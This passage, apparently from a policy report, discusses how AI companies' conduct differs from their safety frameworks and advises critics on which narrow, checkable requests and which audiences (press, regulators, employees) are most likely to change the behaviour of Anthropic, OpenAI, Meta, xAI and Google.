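Anthropic's pause also shows how much a company's conduct can differ from its documents. In February the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and in August it paused part of its work without waiting for anyone else. The August pause was much narrower than the one it had promised, but someone who had read only the framework would not have expected it.

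### What a critic can ask for

Suppose a critic wants Northlake to test its models before its own engineers use them. If she asks the company to take internal risks seriously, the chief executive can satisfy that request by giving an interview. She would do better to ask Northlake to put the rule in its framework, and then to publish the dates when testing ended and when the engineers got the model, so that anyone could check which came first.

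The evidence suggests that companies are more likely to grant requests that are narrow, easy to check and not too expensive. Meta deleted a passage within days of a journalist's question. Requests for outside access have also done well at Anthropic and OpenAI, but a critic should ask about publication rights as well as access. Asking for an open-ended promise to stop is likely to achieve much less, since all four developers that had made such promises have weakened them.

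The best audience for a criticism depends on its subject. Newspaper coverage can make a company respond quickly when the harm is easy to understand and worries voters, especially if a senator or prosecutor then takes up the story. For technical complaints, a regulator that can demand test results or an evaluator already inside the company is more useful. Employees are also a useful audience, though easy to overlook. They persuaded OpenAI's president to withhold a $25 million political donation, and they may know whether a company has kept a promise that outsiders can't check.

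Of the five developers, critics have the most leverage with Anthropic and OpenAI, because both want officials to accept their account of the risks. OpenAI may be less receptive to a critic who is also fighting it over a bill. Meta is worth approaching with a specific demand that an authority could enforce. xAI published its framework and a safety report on Grok 4 after other researchers criticised the company. But it has since stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey and has fought disclosure laws in court, so a critic would probably have more success going through the AI Office.

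Google is the hardest company to judge. It signs codes and gets middling grades, but there is no well-documented case in which a safety critic changed what it did with an AI model. Google may respond to criticism quietly, or it may do little beyond what the law and competition require.
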